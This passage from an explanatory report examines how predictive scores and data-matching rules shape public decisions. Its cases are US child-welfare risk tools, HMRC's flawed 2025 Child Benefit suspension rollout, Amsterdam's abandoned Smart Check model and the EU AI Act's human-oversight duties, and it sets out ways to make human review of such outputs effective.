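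Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports from 2010 to 2020 to compare how decisions about Black and white children changed when the county introduced the tool. The racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 percentage points, and the gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. For removals, they also used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county had to investigate those with or without the tool. False positives and false negatives, judged by later removals, became less common for both groups.

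Two of the three authors have close ties to such tools. Vaithianathan helped to build this one and leads a research programme on risk models with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The method also assumes that, without the tool, decisions for Black and white children would have followed parallel trends. The trends before 2016 are consistent with that assumption but can't prove it.

Fogliato and colleagues had found no change in the gap between investigation rates for reports involving Black children and other reports. Workers investigated 68% and 59% respectively before the tool was introduced, then 62% and 53% afterwards. The data ended in 2017, before the second version of the tool. The researchers calculated that using the score alone to choose the same number of families would have produced rates of 66% and 51%, a wider gap than under the workers' decisions.

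The two studies suggest that the tool may have made workers' decisions more equal, even though following the score alone would have made them less equal. In the 2026 study, the gap narrowed mainly among families with the highest scores, for whom investigation was the default. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found that investigations in that group rose slightly more sharply for white children than for Black children.

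### Access in the morning only

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a tool introduced in December 2021 in another large county in the western US. It makes use of a technical limit that let teams see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Vaithianathan's research centre develops these tools. The full dataset has about 130,000 observations, each recording one child in one report, but the main regressions use only 6,845.

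In the most detailed analysis, use of the score was associated with a drop of about 9 percentage points in the investigation rate for low-risk and medium-risk children, with no matching rise for high-risk children. If the low-risk children did not need a visit, the tool spared some families an unnecessary investigation. The effects faded over time, even though teams seemed to consult the score more often.

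This evidence is weaker than that from the randomised trials. Morning and afternoon teams saw different kinds of reports, and morning teams investigated more of them overall. The ideal check would compare the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions after the tool arrived. The January draft describes such a comparison, but according to the same draft, time records were too unreliable to tell morning from afternoon meetings throughout the study period.

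### When the score is in the middle

Recordings of team meetings show why a score may change few decisions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. None of the researchers had helped to develop the tool. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. Some teams had access to the score, and they were supposed to reach an initial view before looking at it.

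Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but largely ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". Workers accepted an extreme score if it matched the team's view, and otherwise usually explained why the tool might be wrong. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned not to open an investigation, then saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other) and decided that someone should look into the report.

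The transcripts come from one county soon after it began using the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. Still, the transcripts show workers discussing only the score from 1 to 20, although the screen also gave the percentage of children removed at each score. The 1-to-20 scale is easy to misread. In Grimon and Mills's county, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%.

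A mid-range score can also be right on average but wrong for unusual families, just as the hypothetical benefit score was wrong for self-employed claimants. In one Douglas County case, workers thought the tool had counted old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight, but had no information about the step-parent the child was temporarily living with.

When a child from an unusual family gets a middling score, ignoring the score may do no harm, provided that the team looks closely at the new report. The harm comes if the team treats the case as middling because of the score. The Colorado trial is somewhat reassuring because its benefits came mostly from reports that left workers uncertain. But neither study measured outcomes for unusual families with middling scores, so it is unknown whether they benefited too.

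A very low score may be more dangerous for an unusual family, because workers pay attention to it. A family with no local record can score 1 because the tool has nothing to count. Some Douglas County workers understood this. One worker, discussing a child injured during a fight with their mother, guessed that the score would have been 1 if the family had no history. The team would have investigated anyway, because the report described the injury.

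### Predicting harm or predicting the agency

Critics object that the tool predicts what the authorities will do, rather than whether a child will come to harm. A removal requires someone to report the family, a worker to investigate and a court to agree. If the authorities have been quicker to remove poor children than richer children in the same danger, a model can learn that pattern and still look accurate. Haim and Vaithianathan cite Virginia Eubanks among the critics who see such tools as part of a wider growth in surveillance.

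A parent who gets addiction treatment through a public programme may leave an entry in the county's database, while one who pays a private clinic may not, so the first could get a higher score for the same problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues also raise the concern that relying on the tool could disadvantage families for having sought help from the state. They found that workers investigated families with the highest scores at similar rates in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. This suggests that workers did not add to the disadvantage when they overruled those scores, but it does not show whether the scores were fair.

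The developers reply that the score also predicts harm recorded outside the agency. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues tested the Allegheny score against hospital records in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*. Children the tool identified as at risk were considerably more likely to need hospital treatment for injury, abuse or self-harm, according to *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), a press release from Vaithianathan's university, AUT. Grimon and Mills found a similar pattern in Colorado, using hospital records that the developers did not have. Grimon and Mills explain that the developers chose to predict removal because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's own data.

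Allegheny County DHS (2024) adds that the score alone never determines a decision, and that call workers always have discretion to treat it as one part of a wider judgement. Workers could consult the same public records before the tool existed, so dropping the score would not remove the imbalance in the data.

The hospital evidence is good evidence against the claim that the score measures only the agency's habits. It does less to address the complaint about public records, because a score can predict injuries well on average and still be too high for families who use public services, or too low for those who don't. A direct test would compare hospital injuries among children with the same score whose families do and do not use those services. If children whose families use them had fewer injuries, the score would be overstating their risk.

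## UK Child Benefit: a successful pilot and a harmful rollout

Call workers in Allegheny County could compensate for a wrong score by opening the county's records and finding what the score had missed. When HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, piloted a new check on Child Benefit in 2024, its staff also consulted a second set of records before acting. In 2025, HMRC dropped that step from the start of the process and then suspended payments to about 14,400 families who were entitled to them.

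HMRC used a data-matching rule that compared a list of claimants with a list of journeys and picked out people who seemed to have left the country. It was not a model trained on past cases, and it gave no probabilities. But like a predictive score, it flagged people on incomplete information, and its errors can be counted in the same way.

### Claimants who may have moved abroad

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. With some exceptions, claimants must live in the UK, but a parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. HMRC originally estimated these losses at £10–30 million a year, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Total fraud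 and error in Child Benefit was about £270 million.

Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, before each flight. HMRC gave the Home Office a list of claimants, and the Home Office sent back the names of those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. But the records only show who intended to fly. A parent who cancels at the last minute can appear to have left, and one who flies out and comes back by ferry can appear never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the data were only a starting point for enquiries and could not establish where somebody lived.

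### The 2024 pilot

The law that allowed HMRC and the Home Office to share data also required a pilot. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 of them for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or already being under enquiry.

Experienced staff then looked for the remaining people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. This took some judgement, because a payment might be a pension or come from an international employer. They found evidence of continuing work in the UK for 527 people, 12% of all the matches, and did not open enquiries into their families.

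HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 2,245 of the claims ineligible. The hit rate (the share of flags that are correct) was 61%, compared with 50% for HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

The travel data were clearly informative. The 2,245 ineligible claimants made up only 1.1% of the sample, so 3,656 enquiries into randomly chosen claimants would have reached about 41 of them.

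However, some of the 2,245 may have been eligible. HMRC stopped paying people who did not reply to its letter, so a family that had moved house within the UK and never saw it could count as ineligible. About 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, according to *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an article by The Detail, a news site that helped expose the problems. The audit figures seem to allow for these appeals, since they include a decision that HMRC reversed as late as May 2026.

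### Suspending payments before the claimant replies

In the pilot, HMRC suspended the benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, and asked the claimant to prove that they lived in the UK. It had done the same in similar small exercises. Most of the people whose money it stopped turned out to be ineligible, which HMRC took as confirmation that this was the right approach. HMRC also argued in an internal report that a suspension would prompt people to get in touch, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

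A hit rate of 61% is a good reason to open an enquiry. It is a weaker reason to stop the money first, because HMRC could have asked first and suspended only the people who did not reply within a month. That would have cost about one extra month's payment for each ineligible claimant, or £117 for a family with one child at 2026–27 rates. Suspending first is then worthwhile if

0.61 × £117 > 0.39 × harm to an eligible family

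which means if the harm is below about £183. If only 39% of the flagged claimants are ineligible, the limit falls to about £75. A family that has to manage without the money for weeks while it collects bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor could easily suffer more harm than that. And HMRC can try to recover an overpayment afterwards, which makes the case for suspending first weaker still.

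HMRC's assessment before the rollout recognised that some eligible people would lose payments for a time. It estimated that this would affect less than 1% of recipients and expected a "small additional administrational burden" for each. The pilot supports that percentage, with 1,411 eligible families out of 200,000, or 0.7%. But the same share of all 6.9 million families would be about 49,000.

### What HMRC changed

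HMRC had planned to run the full exercise with staff experienced in checking tax credits. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. It therefore moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the payments had stopped. In January 2026, a Treasury minister gave Parliament a different explanation, that HMRC removed the check "to streamline the process" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, 2026). The audit five months later described staffing as the main reason.

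HMRC also lengthened the letter it sent about trips to most European countries. Some recipients could still be eligible under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to decide. The letter grew from six pages to 14 and had 73 questions. HMRC had not tested it on claimants or asked its own customer-service specialists about it. HMRC couldn't say how many people received the longer letter, but believed that most did.

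The last change was an accident. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the data for the rollout covered five years, which made HMRC more likely to question a parent about an absence that ended before the child was born. HMRC did not notice until the rollout had begun, because the Home Office was matching about the same share of claimants as before. Comparing totals would have caught Equifax's faulty credit scores, but here the total stayed steady while the individual cases changed. Checking the dates on a few dozen matches would probably have revealed the mistake.

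Operational and policy staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. In June, HMRC asked the government's data-sharing board to approve a wider rollout on the basis of the pilot, and final approval came in July. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes because it regarded them as internal matters outside the board's remit, and the agreement did not require it to report changes made after the pilot. The board therefore approved the rollout on evidence from a process that HMRC had already decided to alter.

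Nobody at HMRC had overall responsibility for the exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk of moving the payroll check. That risk was visible in the pilot's figures. Without the check, the 527 people with jobs would have been under enquiry too, and the hit rate would have been 54% instead of 61%. In mid-November 2025, after the problems became public, the internal report obtained by The Detail still predicted that about 64% of cases would be ineligible.

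### 23,794 suspended payments

HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries between the start of August and the middle of September, then increased the pace sharply. It realised around mid-October that something was wrong, as more and more claimants phoned and journalists and MPs began asking questions. Even so, it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. By the time it stopped at the end of the month, it had suspended 23,794 claims.

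The Detail reported that one mother had not boarded her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate. Another had missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The Detail also reported that parents had received letters with questions about holidays up to three years earlier.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each decision to suspend a payment. Staff did make these decisions in both the pilot and the rollout, but in the rollout they suspended payments without first checking the payroll records that had cleared one person in eight during the pilot. They could still decide not to suspend a payment, but they had much less information that would give them a reason to do so.

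### Why the hit rates differ

The pilot's 61% and the rollout's results count different people. The 61% excludes people whom the payroll check removed before HMRC opened an enquiry. In the rollout, the check came later, so HMRC had already opened enquiries into the people it cleared. To make the two comparable, the National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC had investigated, including those that the payroll check removed.

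| Result by April 2026 | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

(The payroll check removed 12% of the 4,262 matches that the Home Office returned, and 13% of the 4,183 left after the simpler checks.)

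The hit rate fell from 54% of matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. Among people without a clear payroll record, the rate was 61% in the pilot and 49% (9,010 out of 18,467) in the rollout. Moving the payroll check therefore explains only about half of the drop from 61% to 38%.

HMRC attributes the difference to a concession it made once the problems were known, which let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The auditors think this probably made it easier to pass. If so, some of the people counted as eligible may have left the country. HMRC also used a simpler payroll check than in the pilot, which gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. The use of five years of data may also have contributed, since someone who spent four months abroad in 2021 has had time to come home. Nobody has measured how much each of these mattered.

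Keeping the payroll check would have spared thousands of families, but not most of those affected. The check eventually cleared 5,327 people, while HMRC had to confirm the eligibility of 8,829 others by other means. PAYE doesn't cover self-employed people or parents who live on benefits, and The Detail reports that these groups make up most cases. Parents without an employer were therefore already at greater risk of a false positive in the pilot, where 39% of suspensions affected eligible families. The rollout made this problem worse and extended it to many more families.

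### Why the early figures changed

In January 2026, HMRC told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or 71%, and had found 1,109 ineligible, just under 5%. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* and other coverage reported these figures, which made the exercise look like an almost complete failure. But by March, HMRC was reporting about 13,700 eligible claimants and 9,600 ineligible.

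Part of the revision corrected a recording error that had inflated the number of eligible families. HMRC had included cases that it had assessed but never opened as enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's letter to MPs.

Another reason for the low count of ineligible claimants was that people who still live in the UK and have lost their benefit tend to reply quickly, while people who have left may never reply. HMRC waited, and then treated those who had not responded as having left the country. HMRC's chief executive gave the corrected monthly totals in a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026).

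| | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

Of the cases HMRC closed up to December, 93% were eligible, but about 90% of those it closed in January and February were ineligible. The first results therefore greatly understated the share of ineligible cases, though the newspapers were right that many thousands of families had lost money they were owed. HMRC's forecast of 64% ineligible was too high, as the final figure is about 39%.

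That figure could still fall by about one percentage point as HMRC finishes reconsidering disputed cases. The National Audit Office added to the confusion with a press notice that referred to "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently leaving out the 5,327 who had been cleared through payroll records.

### Flying out of Belfast and home through Dublin

A family in Northern Ireland can fly to Spain from Belfast, fly back to Dublin because it is cheaper, and drive home. British and Irish citizens can cross the land border freely, and the Home Office has no data from Dublin Airport, so its records showed such a family leaving the UK but not returning. More travel data of the same kind would not help, because the family did not return through a UK airport.

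HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them were eligible. Enquiries there found an ineligible claimant 10% of the time, compared with about 40% in the rest of the UK. HMRC had at first told MPs there were only 346 cases.

The problem barely showed in the overall results. Claimants in Northern Ireland accounted for 3.5% of the enquiries, and leaving them out raises the overall hit rate by only about one point. Suppose they made up the same share of the pilot, about 127 enquiries, and only 10% of those were correct. The pilot's hit rate would then have been 61% with them and 63% without them, and the 61% total would have given no one a reason to look at Northern Ireland.

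Unlike many edge cases, this one was easy to recognise beforehand, because HMRC had every claimant's address and the gap in the records was already documented. The National Audit Office found that claimants in Northern Ireland who had travelled anywhere other than Ireland were ineligible about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK. HMRC could therefore have excluded only journeys to Ireland by claimants in Northern Ireland, as it has done since.

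### HMRC's defence

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,400 for each ineligible claimant. Before 2024, HMRC had no reliable way to find people who moved abroad without telling it. The obvious alternative was to ask every family to confirm its eligibility from time to time, which would have made millions of people fill in a form to find the small minority who were ineligible. The National Audit Office accepts that the idea was good and urges HMRC to keep trying new methods.

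HMRC also reacted quickly once it recognised the problem. Within two to four weeks, it had brought back a payroll check, set up a dedicated telephone team and begun to apologise. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments and closed 76% of the eligible cases, and by the end of December it had closed 93%. It backdated payments to everyone it found eligible, but could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average.

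The savings are a strong reason to use the travel data, but they do little to justify the way HMRC ran the rollout. An earlier payroll check would have screened out people who were mostly entitled to the money, and would have reduced the £60 million in savings only slightly. HMRC also points out that complaints stayed low and that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. But claimants had to ask for compensation and show a loss, and HMRC counted complaints for all of its Child Benefit checks together. HMRC took more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, which suggests that the disruption was wider.

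### The 2026 rollout

HMRC started opening enquiries again in March 2026, with 50 new ones a week. It now checks payroll records first and gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. If it suspends a payment, the claimant has another month before a final decision. Claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and can send it online. The Home Office data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC has also excluded people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence.

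By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks compares favourably with 39% in the first rollout in 2025. But the 39% includes people whom the payroll check would now remove. Without them, the 2025 figure is about 51% of closed cases, so on a like-for-like basis the new process has not yet found a higher share of ineligible cases. That may change, because the ineligible cases took longest to close in 2025 and more than four-fifths of the new enquiries were still open in July.

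The hit rate also does not measure the most important improvement, which is that an eligible family now keeps its benefit throughout if it answers the first letter in time. A false positive therefore means some paperwork for such a family rather than the loss of several weeks' money. This would be true even if the travel data were no more accurate than before.

HMRC now expects to save less over the first five years than the £350 million the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, it is considering searching a longer period for absences, as it did by accident in 2025. This time it plans to exclude absences that ended before the claim began, and to avoid investigating the same person twice.

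### A learned model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam also tested a system for selecting benefit claims to investigate, but reached the opposite decision. The city trained its model, Smart Check, on past welfare applications. The model used 15 pieces of data, including the applicant's housing, income and assets.

According to *Researchworthiness*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, three officials were involved before the city could refuse an application the model had flagged. One checked whether it needed an investigation, a second carried out the investigation, and a third made the decision. The city trained staff and wrote instructions to guard against automation bias. Officials could also refer applications the model had not flagged, so they had a chance to catch its false negatives. By contrast, HMRC opened no enquiries into unmatched claimants in its pilot, so it could not tell how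 many emigrants the travel data had missed.

The city found ethnic bias in early tests of Smart Check and adjusted the model to reduce it. Before the pilot, the city believed that the model selected applications better than its staff and treated almost all groups more equally. It tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023. The city also let journalists run tests on its data, and their Lighthouse Reports article, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, found that the live model was still biased and no more effective than caseworkers. The city abandoned Smart Check after spending hundreds of thousands of euros.

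Some critics conclude that no model should select people for welfare investigations. The city's pilot can't settle that question, but it exposed a weakness that results on past data had not shown, before the city relied on the model for everyone. HMRC's pilot could not expose the weaknesses of the rollout in the same way, because HMRC changed the process after testing it.

### A new test for Universal Credit

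The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most other UK benefits, is now testing its own model. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that an AI model would help to select claims for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, for Targeted Case Reviews. The DWP says that staff will make all the decisions, but researchers have warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

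In October, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's answer that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true even though the model selects claimants for a Targeted Case Review. Such a review checks whether someone is getting the right amount, and can find an underpayment as well as fraud, according to *Targeted Case Review*, a guide by the Welfare Benefits Unit, an advice charity. But a claimant whom the model selects may still be suspected of fraud as a result.

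The DWP has used a machine-learning model before, to flag risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. Staff reviewed the flagged requests and rejected about 7,000 over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million. These figures leave out the flagged requests that staff approved, so they don't show what share of flagged requests were rejected. For the new test, the department would need to publish how many of the selected claims were correct and how the results varied between groups. It would also need to compare the selected claims with claims that staff chose without the model, and to measure the results again if it changed the staff or the checks before a wider rollout.

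## Rules that require a human check, and what makes a check work

HMRC said it had not used automated decision-making because staff had made each decision to suspend a payment. Laws on automated scoring also often depend on human involvement. Some protect people only when nobody was involved in the decision, and others require an organisation to put someone in charge of checking. How much protection a check gives depends on what the person doing it can find out and do.

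### Essential services in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Annex III* to the Act lists the uses that count, and its fifth point covers essential private and public services:

- deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, and granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming them
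- assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance
- classifying emergency calls, deciding who gets emergency help first, and triaging emergency patients

Other points on the list cover recruitment, university admissions and some uses in criminal justice.

A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes software that flags benefit applications for an official to investigate in its draft examples of high-risk systems, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. It also includes a credit bureau's score when other companies use it to decide, which fits the SCHUFA judgment. Software that forecasts floods or wildfires is high-risk if it also sends out firefighters, but not if it only makes forecasts.

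In the same examples, some supporting tools are exempt from the high-risk rules. Software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on health benefits is exempt because the official must still review the relevant information in the reports. The exemption rests on the assumption that busy officials will not start relying on the summary alone.

The Act applies only to AI systems, and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* states that not every automated decision system is an AI system. HMRC's comparison of two lists might therefore have fallen outside the Act even in an EU country.

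### Duties of developers and users

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output in any particular case and "remain aware" of automation bias.

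The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell people when it uses a system on the list to make, or help make, decisions about them.

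Some of these duties address problems in earlier sections. The authority to reverse an output let call workers in Allegheny County investigate families whose scores were too low. But Article 14 names only one way of misusing a score, automation bias. Most of the bail judges and many of the recruiters lost accuracy by doing the opposite, overriding good advice, and training that warned them only about automation bias could have made this worse.

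Awareness is also hard to test. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the reviewer's caseload, the screen design and managers' attitude to overrides may matter more. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty will be difficult to enforce. The deployer's duty could also become just paperwork. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many companies that have to document their human oversight simply point to an organisational chart.

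### Postponed until December 2027

None of these duties of providers and deployers applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the dates.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for the uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
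| New systems in regulated products, such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

An older system is one that was already on the market or in use when the duties began for its type. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without meeting any of these duties. Whether it can will depend largely on which updates count as a significant change.

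The stated reason for the delay was that companies had no technical standards to follow and some countries had no regulator. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as finished and the rest as still in development. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had not yet appointed authorities to supervise some kinds of system.

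The same amendment weakened a duty that already applied, which required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The status of Article 86 is less clear. According to *EU AI Act*, an online copy of the law, the article lets a person significantly harmed by a decision based on a listed system ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Article 86 is not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed. Until December 2027, people in the EU may have to rely mainly on the GDPR's protection against fully automated decisions.

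### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's list, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, a significant decision has counted as fully automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, but the Act does not specify how long a reviewer should spend or what evidence they must see.

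The Act also made it easier to fully automate significant decisions. An organisation used to need a contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent. Now it needs none of these for most decisions, as long as it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

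These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved from the start. This makes sense when the reviewer considers the case properly. But if courts and regulators accept a quick glance as meaningful involvement, someone whose claim is refused after such a glance gets no proper check and loses the right to demand one. HMRC's suspensions would be a hard case under this test, because staff could reject a suspension but had not yet checked the payroll records.

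### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. Green wrote that the evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies assign to them, because they fail to spot bad outputs and their overrides often make decisions worse. Green also argued that a policy relying on such a check lets an agency use a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who approved the output.

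Before the agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to show that doing so is appropriate and to produce evidence that its planned human check works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that the first step is too general. Call workers in Allegheny County, who had other records to consult, made up for many scores that were too low. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accepts that oversight easily fails and can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no power to do so. It treats this largely as a design problem. In its framework, a reviewer who handles single cases is only one layer of oversight. Developers watch for trends across many cases, and compliance staff can order changes to the system.

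A second reply is that approval by an institution can fail too. A government board approved HMRC's wider use of travel data based on a pilot, after HMRC had decided to move the payroll check. Green's process would have caught this only if the approval had lapsed when the procedure changed.

Neither reply meets Green's demand for evidence. The AI Act comes closest with its fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must complete before first using a high-risk system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must describe the human oversight measures. But an agency can describe those measures accurately without knowing whether they catch any errors.

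### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they distinguish three levels of success. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, the person detects bad outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person corrects bad outputs and trusts good ones, so that the person and the system together do better than either alone. The recruiters and most of the bail judges did not reach this level.

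Information the system lacks seems to matter most to whether a human check works. The students in Zurich, who had only the information given to the model, could not tell which predictions were badly wrong. A payslip, a conversation with the applicant or a second database gives a reviewer a chance to spot such errors.

Reviewers also need time to use that information. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking all 10,000 cases in the invented example takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year for one person. A service that employs one reviewer for one day a week can check about 2,000 cases properly or give all 10,000 two minutes each. If the important evidence is in a file that takes ten minutes to read, checking 2,000 cases properly is better, provided the service picks the right ones.

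Authority to override is of little use to someone who expects to be punished for using it. Suppose a reviewer regards every wrong decision as a loss of £100, but expects blame worth another £200 if the mistake results from an override. With q for the chance that the output is wrong, overriding makes sense to the reviewer only if

q × £100 > (1 − q) × £300

which means if q is above 75%. Without the extra blame, the limit would be 50%. The reviewer will therefore let through an output that is 70% likely to be wrong. Real pressures of this kind are plausible. Judges near an election followed recommendations to jail people more often, and call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring case without an investigation.

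Removing all consequences for overriding the output would not be ideal, since many overrides are mistakes. A service could ask reviewers for a short written reason whether they accept or reject the output, and judge them on their results across many cases. The written reasons would also show managers which facts led to good overrides.

### Judging first and planting errors

A service can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score, which should make the score less likely to shape what they notice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI system less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

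Judging first does not reliably protect a correct answer, either. The radiologists in Sweden who reread old mammograms first judged each one unaided, yet with software they still dismissed some of the cancers they had found. Judging first makes most sense where reviewers are at least as accurate as the system or have evidence of their own. If they are much less accurate, it will do harm by making them more attached to their first opinion. It also takes as long as a full unaided review, so much of the saving the system was meant to bring is lost.

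The clearest advantage of having reviewers record a judgement before they see the score is that the service can later see which correct judgements they abandoned after seeing it, and which errors it helped them fix.

Planted errors measure how many of the system's mistakes a reviewer catches. Airports already test screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The American hospital study showed that it can also be done in medicine, by slipping scans with cancer into radiologists' normal work.

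A benefits office could test a reviewer by adding 50 old claims with known errors to their queue over several months. If the reviewer catches 35, the estimated detection rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The office must also include correct outputs, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It must remove the planted claims before they affect anyone's money.

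A test with planted errors measures only how well the human check catches similar errors. If managers plant obvious mistakes, they will overestimate how well the check works. They also cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has discovered.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiments offer a way to decide which cases need a person at all. Agarwal and colleagues start with a calibrated estimate x, the AI's stated chance that a statement is true. They then measure V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing that estimate. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x when it answered "true" and 1 − x when it answered "false". So the rule is to automate a case if

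max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise to give it to a person. By this rule, people should decide the statements that the AI gave a 50% chance, where they did better than it would have done alone, and the service should automate those at 24%, where they did worse.

The first experiment measured V(x) across the whole range of estimates. The researchers used it to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested all five in a second experiment. Under two of the policies, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, with or without seeing its estimates. Under the other three, people decided every case and saw the exact estimate, a simplified version with only three possible values, or no estimate. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy.

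Automating the high-confidence cases worked best, with or without the estimates. When people had to decide every case, seeing the estimate made them significantly more accurate, and the three-value version worked about as well as the exact one. A service that is legally required to have a person decide every case can therefore benefit from a simple score, but it may do worse than one that automates the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to staff.

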